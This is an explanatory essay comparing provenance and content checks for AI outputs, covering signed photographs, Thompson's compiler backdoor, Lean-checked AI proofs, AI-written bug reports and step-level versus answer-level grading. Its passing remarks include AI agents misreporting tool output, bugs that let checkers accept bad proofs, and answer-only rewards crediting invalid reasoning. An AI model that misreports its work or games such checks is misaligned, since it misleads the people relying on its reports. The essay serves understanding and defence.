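# Checking provenance versus inspecting content when deciding whether to trust AI outputs

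## Two kinds of check and what each can show

Someone deciding whether to rely on something an AI system made, or may have made, can inspect the thing itself or check its provenance. Inspecting it means reading the text, running the program or looking closely at the picture. Checking provenance means finding out where it came from and how it was produced. The choice comes up for photographs, news text, mathematical proofs, computer code, AI model files and the data used to train AI models.

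Suppose an editor has two photographs of a flooded railway station and room to print one. The first has no information about its source, but the light, reflections and station signs all look right. The second has a valid digital signature, a value that ties the file to whoever holds a particular secret key, but nobody in the newsroom has heard of the signer. Neither is clearly safer to print, because the first could be an excellent fake and the second could be a fake signed by the person who made it.

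A *provenance check* examines records of who made an artifact, from what, by which steps and with what later changes. The artifact is the text, image, proof, model file or dataset being judged. A *content check* uses only the artifact itself, by reading, testing, measuring or running it. For example, verifying the signature on the second photograph is a provenance check, while looking for impossible shadows in either photograph is a content check.

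### Two questions and two kinds of evidence

Checks differ in the question they are meant to answer and in the evidence they use. The question may be about origin (did a camera take this picture?) or about correctness and safety (did the station flood? does the code work?). The evidence may be a record about the artifact, as in a provenance check, or the artifact itself, as in a content check. All four combinations exist, and often a provenance check is used to judge whether something is good, or a content check to judge where it came from.

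| | Evidence: a record about the artifact | Evidence: the artifact itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Where did it come from?** | A signed credential on a photograph | A watermark in the pixels or the wording |
| **Is it correct or safe?** | The maker's record of reliable work | A machine-checked proof |

Checking a signed credential is the standard example of a provenance check. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the main standard for such credentials on media files. A watermark is a pattern that a generator embeds in content as it produces it, and that someone with a key or decoder can detect later. Testing for a watermark is a content check because it reads only the image or text, but the result is about origin. In a machine-checked proof, a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote it.

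Unlike other evidence of correctness, a maker's record of reliable work is useful only once it is established that the maker produced the output. If a news agency's photographs have held up for twenty years, an editor has some reason to believe the next one without inspecting it, but only after confirming that it came from the agency. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of cryptographic tools for AI, describes the same step from origin to correctness with weather data. Software can prove that a report of rain in New York came from a particular website but not that it rained, although the site's trustworthiness is often a good proxy for the data's.

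### When origin and correctness come apart

C2PA's own explainer says that information about a file's history can help a reader judge the file but does not by itself establish that the content is true. For example, Allen and colleagues point out that a person can display an AI-generated image on a good monitor and photograph the screen with a camera that signs its pictures. The resulting file has a valid credential, which accurately records that a real camera took the photograph, even though the scene on the monitor never happened.

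In September 2025, the photographer Adam Horshack got a fake image signed without photographing a screen. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he generated a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, encoded it in Nikon's raw file format and used a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode of a Nikon Z6 III to make the camera sign it. The provenance record was false as well as the image, because the signature came from a real Nikon camera but no camera had taken the picture.

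A falsehood can have a known origin without any technical trick. On January 22, 2026, the White House posted a picture on X of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney who had taken part in a protest against immigration enforcement. The picture showed her in tears. Fortune (2026) reported that it was an altered copy, and that the account of Kristi Noem, the Homeland Security secretary, had already posted the original. Both pictures came from official accounts of the same government, so a reader could not tell from their origin which one to believe.

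Levy Armstrong answered the next day by releasing a video of the arrest, the Associated Press (2026) reported. A private person's recording has no institution behind it and usually no signature, but it can still be the accurate account. The same is true of most accurate photographs. Allen and colleagues note that people create and share the vast majority of digital content with tools that do not support signed records. A file that starts with a credential can also lose it later, or an editing program can leave the record out of date. C2PA answers "maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials, and adds that nobody should draw a conclusion from the absence alone.

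A rule of believing only signed material would therefore reject much that is true. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026), Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, describes the harm such habits can do. He names two ways a society can fail when fabrication is easy and verification is hard: credulity, where people believe convincing fakes, and cynicism, where they believe nothing, including sound evidence. Cynicism benefits anyone caught on a genuine recording, because they can call it a fake.

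### Hashes, signatures, certificates and revocation

Most provenance checks on digital files use a *hash*, a short value that a program computes from a file. Changing a single pixel in an image changes its hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is not feasible in practice. Two people can therefore compare hashes to confirm that they have identical files, however large, without sending the files. The hash does not identify who made the file.

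A *digital signature* supplies that link. The signer has two matching keys, one secret and one public. Signing software uses the secret key and the file's hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made for this file with the matching secret key. If someone later alters the file, its hash changes and the check fails. In a C2PA credential, the signer puts statements about the picture and a hash of the picture into a list called a manifest and signs it, so changing either the picture or the statements makes the check fail.

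A public key is only a long number, so a *certificate* connects it to a name. A certificate is a signed statement in which an issuer vouches that a given key belongs to a given camera maker, publisher or person. The checking software keeps a trust list of issuers it accepts. Without that list, a certificate proves very little, because anyone can generate a pair of keys, write a famous company's name into a certificate and sign it. *Photo news*, a column on the German technology site heise, compares the arrangement to the padlock in a web browser, which also depends on certificates that a site must renew and an issuer can withdraw.

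*Revocation* is the issuer's announcement that a certificate is no longer valid, for example because a thief has copied the secret key. It works only if the checking software looks for the announcement. After Horshack's discovery, Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued. But PetaPixel reported that the available checking tools did not look for revocation by default, so they still accepted the pug image. When Horshack turned on the revocation check, the image failed. Cameras that already held a certificate could also keep signing new pictures until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service.

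A valid signature is evidence only that the holder of a particular key signed this exact file and that an issuer on the checker's trusted list had tied that key to a name. If the software also checked whether the certificate had been revoked, the signature is evidence that the issuer had not revoked it.

### How far a result should change a belief

Many content checks give an answer that is only probably right, and their results are easy to misread. Suppose a newspaper runs every photograph it receives through a *detector*, a classifier that estimates from the content alone whether a machine made an image. For illustration, suppose the detector flags 90% of machine-made photographs and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones, so its *false-positive rate* is 5%.

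The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For a flag from this detector, and the claim that a machine made the photograph, it is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. To use it, write the belief before the test as odds and multiply:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

If one in fifty of the photographs that reach the newspaper is machine-made, then among 5,000 photographs the detector flags 90 of the 100 fakes and 245 of the 4,900 genuine ones. Nearly three out of four flagged photographs are therefore genuine. The flag is still useful, since it raises the probability that a photograph is fake from 2% to about 27%, but it is a reason to look further and a poor reason to accuse anybody.

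A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and both photographs of the station leave the editor in roughly that position. Ferrara argues that courts, banks and newsrooms built their procedures when certain kinds of proof were costly to fabricate and therefore informative. In the terms used here, a convincing picture of a flood was once far more probable if the flood was real. Once a forger can produce an equally convincing picture for almost nothing, the ratio for "it looks right" drops towards 1. The unknown signature is little better as evidence that the station flooded, because honest and dishonest people can sign a file equally easily. But the editor can follow it up. The same key may have signed other pictures whose accuracy the newsroom can check, and a signer who comes forward will find it hard to disown the file.

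### What every check takes for granted

A record depends on its signer, and checking the signer takes more records. Tests have the same problem, because each depends on the tool that carries it out, and checking that tool takes more tools. The classic statement of the problem is a lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) described an attack on the compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the binary code a machine runs.

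Thompson first changed the compiler so that it would recognise the Unix login program and, while translating it, add a second password known to Thompson. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so Thompson added another change. Unix programmers also used the compiler to translate new versions of the compiler itself, and the second change made it insert both changes whenever they did. Thompson then translated the altered source once, installed the resulting binary as the official compiler, and deleted both changes from the source. From then on, the compiler kept adding the password to the login program and both changes to new versions of itself, although someone who read every line of source code for the two programs would find nothing wrong.

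Thompson concluded that no scrutiny of source code protects a user from untrusted code, and suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. In effect, he advised checking provenance rather than content. But a provenance check can also miss the problem, because an honest developer who built the login program with the corrupt compiler would have signed the result in good faith, and the signature would have passed every test.

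Tools can also fail without any attacker. When The Intercept (2026) ran the White House picture of Levy Armstrong through SynthID, Google's watermarking system, the first result indicated that someone had altered it with Google's AI tools. Tests after publication gave different results. Comparison with the original showed that the picture had been changed, but the watermark results alone could not show which program was used.

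Trust in a signed record depends on mathematics as well as on the signer and the issuer. The claim that only the key holder can sign assumes that forging a signature takes more computing than anyone will commit, and the amount needed can fall. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, discusses researchers who forged signatures in RSA, a widely used signature scheme, without recovering the secret key. They needed 1,380 processor-core years, and the method worked only on an old key length of 1,024 bits and on signatures without the padding that people add in practice. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that in November 2026 AI agents working with cryptographers made it easier to forge signatures at that key length. Keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure.

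On December 2, the US National Security Agency and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that a presidential order of June 2026 sets a 2031 deadline for moving the most important systems to digital signatures that resist quantum computers. C2PA plans to support such signatures once common software libraries do. A photograph that may serve as evidence decades from now could need a new signature, even if its current one is sound today.

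Nobody can follow this chain of dependence to its end, but a checker can make an attack much harder by using unrelated tools. David Wheeler's doctoral dissertation describes a defence against the compiler attack in Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler is a faithful translation of its source, and the process gives the same output every time, the final binary should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. To pass this check, Thompson would have had to corrupt the second compiler too, in a way that reproduced the same hidden changes.

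## Outputs that can be checked whatever their origin: proofs and programs

A checker can judge some outputs without knowing who made them. Suppose somebody claims that 8,633 is not prime because it equals 89 × 97. One multiplication is enough to check this, whether the factors came from a mathematician, an AI model or a lucky guess. Finding the factors takes more work than checking them, and for numbers hundreds of digits long the difference is enormous.

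Ordinary mathematical proofs are harder to check, because authors skip steps and readers miss errors. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a *formal proof* as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, which in practice takes a computer. Writing one used to take years. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, so hardly anyone will read it, and its value depends on how well a machine can check it.

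### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, and the most popular one among mathematicians. An author first states the theorem, using definitions that have one exact meaning in Lean. Many of these come from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. The author then writes the proof, often as short commands to simplify an expression or look for a suitable theorem. A part of Lean called the elaborator expands the commands into a complete *proof term*, in which every inference is explicit. Finally, a small program called the *kernel* checks that each inference in the term follows a rule of Lean's logic and that the whole term proves the statement.

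The design does not rely on anything before the kernel. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains that an attacker could bypass the elaborator, so the kernel has to reject bad proofs on its own. An AI model can therefore find a proof by any method, including trial and error. Langley (2026) points out in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is correct, what matters is that a proof exists, and its contents hardly matter.

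### What a reader still has to check

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a mathematics blog, gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A false statement does no harm, since nobody will be able to prove it. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept a proof of the weaker statement.

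Some statements are far longer. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions.

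A reader must also find out which *axioms* a proof uses, meaning the statements it assumes without proof, because a careless or dishonest author could assume the theorem itself. Lean can list every axiom behind a result. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, and any others on the list need an explanation. The first standard axiom makes logically equivalent statements equal, the second lets one pick an element from any non-empty collection, and the third is a technical rule for treating related objects as equal.

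Finally, the checker itself must be *sound*, meaning that it never accepts a proof of something false. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which Ramana Kumar had published and which was made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. A week-old version of nanoda, a checker written by a different programmer in a different language, also accepted the disproof. The disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the kernel bug.

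Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the episode as evidence against relying on second checkers. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through, and he compared using one to towing a spare car that also won't start. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system specialised in security had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson by showing that a second checker can catch what the kernel misses, although these mistakes came from a deliberate search and not from false proofs that people had published.

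Since then Lean's developers have added checkers that come with their own proofs. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A fault in the compiler that builds con-leche could still make it give wrong results. The developers also wrote a version in another programming language, con-ron, because the same fault is unlikely to occur in two unrelated compilers. David Wheeler's defence against Ken Thompson's corrupt compiler uses the same idea.

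### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim proofs of it every year and that almost all are wrong. Alpöge's release consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no paper for referees to read.

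The statement, by contrast, is a single line of Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that produced it. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number s:

if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, … and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

Without the exception for the negative even numbers, which are long-known zeros, the statement would be false. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* retells the history of the exception for 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's construction gives it one, about −0.977. Loeffler's first version of the statement had no exception for 1, and two other mathematicians pointed out that the formal statement would be trivially false if the artificial value were 0. It took experts to notice this risk, although the exception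 makes no difference because the value is not 0.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, had posted results for most of the checks by the evening of the release. All the files compiled, and the proof used only the three standard axioms. Nanoda accepted the full proof in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three, both on large computers. Another tool confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was the one in Mathlib. Sutherland also checked provenance by comparing 8,322 Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies. The verdict on the content depended on this check, because a doctored library could have changed what ζ meant.

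The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. The independent checkers worked from this export, a file of plain data, so malicious code hidden in the 17 million lines could not interfere with them. This precaution was warranted because *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) had shown in September that a bug outside the kernel could make Lean display check marks beside a nonsensical proof, and Alpöge's release used one of the affected versions.

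Claude also wrote one of the checkers, con-leche, and the proof that it is sound, under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. Sutherland ran the checks with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anyone who suspected Claude of favouring its own work could use nanoda or Lean's own kernel instead. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) counts 36 checkers in a public collection and says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

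On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. The next day, Rubinstein (2026) reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels had accepted it. Mathematicians still lack a complete, readable account of why the theorem is true. Rubinstein's working guide runs to 265 pages and depends on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

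### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A release from OpenAI six weeks earlier was much more uneven. On October 6, the company posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems, and within a day it withdrew three of them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error broke an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on the same construction, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement.

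About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three that OpenAI withdrew did not. Lean's kernel would have caught the wrong sign. But having Lean code did not mean that Lean had checked a paper's main result. Xena counted 290 theorems with code and found that in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. By mid-November, nobody had run the full set of tests on many of the papers.

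Checking a proof is easy compared with finding one, but it takes equipment and expertise that not everyone has. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Signed programs and programs with proofs

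Most people who install software rely on its origin. Their computer checks the company's digital signature, but they depend on the company's care and honesty for what the program does.

In 1997, the computer scientist George Necula proposed an alternative, *proof-carrying code*, in which the receiver needs no information about the author and no keys, certificates or trust list. The receiver first publishes a safety policy, for example that a program must never read memory outside its own area. The author sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The receiver's software then derives a logical formula from the program it received. The formula holds only if the program is safe, and a small checker tests whether the proof establishes it. A proof of some other program's safety will fail. If someone tampers with the program on the way, either the check fails or the altered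 program still obeys the policy.

The proof covers only what is in the policy. Thompson's login program with its secret second password could have passed a memory-safety check, since accepting an extra password doesn't break any memory rules. To catch the second password, the receiver would have needed a policy stating exactly which passwords the program may accept. A complete specification of a large program can be as hard to get right as the program itself.

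The other obstacle has been the amount of work that proofs require. The engineers who proved the correctness of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the code, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of program. Langley expects AI models to take over much of this work. They are well suited to it because a failed attempt at a proof uses only computing time and the checker will not accept a bad proof.

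### What tests prove

Programmers usually test software instead of proving it correct. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If they match, the program handled that input correctly on that occasion. Even many passed tests don't prove that it will handle every input correctly. Similarly, mathematicians have tried the Collatz procedure on a huge number of integers without finding an exception, but the conjecture remains unproven.

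Passing many random tests can show that a program probably fails no more than a certain fraction of the time. If it fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. A program that fails once in 1,000 inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests. After 3,000 passes, a tester can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, as long as the test inputs resemble those the program will receive in use.

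An attacker's inputs do not resemble the ones used in testing. There are about 6.6 quadrillion possible passwords of eight keyboard characters, so random testing would almost certainly never find Thompson's. Testing a repair has a similar weakness. In *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026) warn that an AI-written patch can pass its test while adding a new security flaw the test was not designed to find.

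Failing a test is much stronger evidence than passing one. If a file makes a program crash, anyone can confirm this by running the program on that file, no matter who found the file.

### AI-written vulnerability reports

That is the main argument for ignoring authorship when judging vulnerability reports, in which outsiders tell a program's maintainers about a security flaw, often for a reward. Ding and colleagues object to using AI detectors and watermarks on these reports because such tools address where a report came from, not whether it is correct. They want maintainers to treat AI output as a hypothesis and test it mechanically. Lean's history supports this approach. An AI system found real mistakes in the kernel, and Ilunga's team at the security firm Trail of Bits was using an OpenAI model when it found the check-mark bug. A filter that rejected AI-assisted reports would have discarded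 both findings.

But someone has to test each report. The volunteers behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ran a scheme that rewarded people for reporting flaws in it. By mid-2025, Ding and colleagues write, about 20% of the submissions were low-quality AI text and only around 5% described a real flaw. Good writing is no longer a rough sign of careful work, as it once was. In January 2026, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the scheme would end, to remove the incentive to submit poorly supported claims.

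When maintainers cannot check every report, they can use origin to decide where to start. Suppose that 100 reports arrive in a week, five of them describe real flaws, and the team has time to check 20. If the team picks at random, it will find one real flaw on average. Now suppose that ten of the reports come from people who have been right before, and that three of the five real flaws are among them. If the team reads those ten first and then picks ten of the others at random, it will find a little over three on average. The sender's record is more useful than whether the sender used AI, since careful researchers use it too. The drawback is that a real flaw reported by a newcomer may wait for weeks.

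Maintainers can reduce that burden by asking every sender for a working demonstration of the flaw. Like proof-carrying code, this moves most of the effort to the person making the claim. Maintainers still have to run the demonstration themselves, because AI agents sometimes misreport what their tools produced.

Origin also affected the order of checking for the Riemann hypothesis. Maier writes that this claim differed from the usual ones because its author was a serious number theorist and the release was in a form that a computer could check. A stranger with the same files might have waited longer for someone to spend the computing time, but the kernels would still have accepted the proof.

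### When a correct text is not enough

Theoretical computer scientists have recently begun to ask for more than a correct paper. The ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field, adopted new rules for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the change to AI tools, which have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. Such a paper may be entirely correct, but people also attend the conference to meet and learn about new work, and a speaker who cannot answer basic questions is of little use to them.

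STOC's new rules limit each author to five submissions. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, partly because the committee thinks authors should be willing to stand behind their work. Every listed author must be human, but authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it.

The most unusual requirement is a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the paper. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help prepare the slides but not give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, whatever its technical merits. A paper could therefore be rejected even if every kernel accepts its proof. The video provides evidence of whether the authors understand what they have submitted, which nobody can learn from the text alone now that a model can write it.

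The committee calls the rules experiments. After about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, it had expected between 1,200 and 1,600, or perhaps many more without a limit. STOC's public list has 1,665. A cap on submissions per author doesn't stop the total from rising as more authors submit, and reviewers still have to decide which papers to read closely.

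## Checking the reasoning or only the answer

Few answers from AI models come with a formal proof, but many come with written working. Reasoning models, which developers now use for mathematics and programming, write out a long series of steps before they answer. Someone judging the result can compare the final answer with a known correct one, or read the steps and look for a mistake. Developers have the same choice when they train a model, because training needs a way to tell good outputs from bad ones.

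*Outcome supervision* means training or judging a model by its final answer alone, while *process supervision* means training or judging it by the steps that lead to that answer. The two can disagree when a bad step leads to a right answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model was asked how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and gave the right answer, 12.

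Process supervision is a content check, even though it concerns how an answer came about. The grader has no record of what happened inside the model and instead reads the model's written account, which is as much a part of the output as the answer. A provenance check would use a record from outside that text, such as a signed log of which model received the question and what it returned. The log could confirm that nobody had altered the working, but not that each step follows from the one before.

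### How a step grader works

A *process reward model* is a grader, usually a language model itself, that estimates whether each step of a solution is correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built one. A model first wrote solutions to mathematics problems, with one step per line. People then marked the steps as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for doubtful cases, such as a step that was technically valid but a poor suggestion. For most solutions, they stopped at the first negative step. The researchers then trained another model to predict the human label at the end of each step.

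The trained grader gives each step a probability of being correct. Lightman and colleagues multiplied these to get one score for the whole solution:

solution score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a model is asked what percentage of a school's 64 pupils walk to school, given that 16 do. It writes the solution below, and a grader gives it these scores, which are invented for illustration.

| Step | Score |
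|---|---|
| 16 of the 64 pupils walk. | 0.99 |
| As a fraction, that is 16/64. | 0.97 |
| Cross out the 6 above the line and the 6 below it to get 1/4. | 0.40 |
| 1/4 is 25%. | 0.98 |

The step scores multiply to 0.38. Crossing out digits is an invalid method that happens to work for these numbers, so the solution would get full marks if only its final answer were checked. Another solution might divide both numbers by 16 and score 0.98 on each of four steps, for a product of 0.92. Software choosing between the two by these scores would pick the second.

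Multiplying the step scores penalizes long solutions. Forty correct steps scored at 0.98 each give a product of only 0.45. Using the lowest step score instead would avoid this, but Lightman and colleagues tried both and got better results from the product.

The usefulness of a step's score also depends on what it estimates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as the probability that the solution so far will lead to the correct final answer. This is easier to estimate than the step's correctness, because software can finish the solution many times from that point and count the right answers without human labels. But a model that has crossed out the sixes will nearly always go on to give the correct answer, 25%, so a grader trained this way could score the bad step close to 1.

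### Early comparisons on mathematics problems

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a task in ordinary language. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers. One version of their model learned by imitating people's step-by-step solutions, which is process supervision. Another wrote its own solutions and learned from those that ended in the right number, which is outcome supervision.

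The researchers measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of test problems a model got wrong. Reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems in which human reviewers found at least one bad step, based on 200 solutions from each model. Each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a selection method picked one. The first method in the table is a majority vote, which takes the most common answer. The others use a grader trained either on whether final answers were right or on human labels for each step.

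| What the model learned from | How one solution was picked | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Grader trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Right answers | Grader trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | Grader trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

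The two versions gave almost equally good answers. But with majority voting, about one in five right answers from the outcome-trained version contained a bad step, compared with one in nine from the other. The reviewers often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The rates are 31.7% and 18.0% if one reviewer's objection is enough, and 7.9% and 4.8% if both must object. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the outcome-trained version has the higher rate under either standard.

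Unexpectedly, the grader trained only on whether final answers were right agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with the answer labels it had learned from (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. When they trained a model on this grader's scores instead of directly on right answers, its reasoning error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may not carry over to other subjects, since in mathematics a bad step usually spoils the answer.

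Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, from the MATH collection, and far more labels, about 800,000 across 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They tested each grader by having it pick the best of many solutions to the same problem. The grader trained on steps picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on answers and 61.3% for majority voting.

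Those two graders had learned from different solutions, so the comparison was not entirely fair. The researchers then ran a smaller experiment in which every grader learned from the same solutions and the large step grader replaced the human labellers. Training on step labels worked better than training on answer labels at every amount of data. The researchers suggest that Uesato and colleagues saw little difference in final answers because they had collected relatively few step labels.

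All of these percentages measure how often the final answer was right. They are good evidence that step labels help a grader find right answers, but some of the solutions the grader picked may still contain bad steps.

### Whether step labels are necessary

Step labels are expensive, because someone has to read and understand every line. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied whether a learner needs them in principle. In their setting, a model takes H steps, each step earns a reward, and the data show only the total. Their method finds the step rewards that best fit the recorded totals, then trains on these estimates as if somebody had supplied them. They prove that the error in predicting how much reward a new strategy will earn is, up to a constant factor, at most

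H^(3/2) × √(C × log(K/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of recorded attempts, K is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The theorem assumes that the true reward function is one of the K candidates.

C measures *coverage*, or how well the data represent what the new strategy will do. It is the largest ratio, across all actions and situations, of how often the new strategy takes an action in a given situation to how often the data show it there. If the new strategy depends on an action that rarely appears in the data, C is very large and the guarantee is useless.

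The theorem is surprising because the data need to cover only individual moves, whereas learning from totals was usually thought to require data covering whole sequences. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options at each, earlier choices do not affect later situations, and the data come from choosing at random. A new strategy that always makes the same 20 choices makes each of its moves twice as often as the data do, so C is 2. But its complete sequence appears only about once in a million random attempts, so needing to cover whole sequences would make learning from totals hopeless for long tasks. The theorem weakens the case that step labels are statistically necessary because, with good coverage, a learner can make up for missing labels with extra data, and the amount needed grows moderately with the number of steps.

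The coverage assumption is much harder to satisfy for a language model that writes one word fragment at a time. Its situation at any point includes everything it has written so far, so two solutions share a situation only if they are identical up to that point. Jia and colleagues note that covering individual moves then amounts to covering whole sequences. In the 20-step example, the ratio goes back up to a million.

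The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. A mark for a right answer doesn't have to be such a sum. In the school example, only three of the four steps are sound, but the answer still earns full marks. The theorem is therefore about learning to earn a reward and gives no reason to think that checking answers will expose bad reasoning.

In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to learners that gather their own data as they go. They found a similar guarantee, but also constructed a two-step problem in which the reward depends on d features. A learner that sees only the total reward needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with d, while one that sees each step's reward needs a number that grows roughly as d². They built the problem to show this gap, so it does not indicate how common such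 tasks are in practice.

### Why developers turned to checkable answers

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained largely on answers that software can check. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that was trained without human-written solutions or learned graders. A program compared the model's final answers in mathematics with the known ones and ran tests on its code. The model also got a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

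For each question, the model made 16 attempts, and the training method compared each one with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of the 16 attempts are right and the format reward is left out, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. An attempt that reaches the right answer by crossing out the sixes gets the same advantage as one that uses sound arithmetic.

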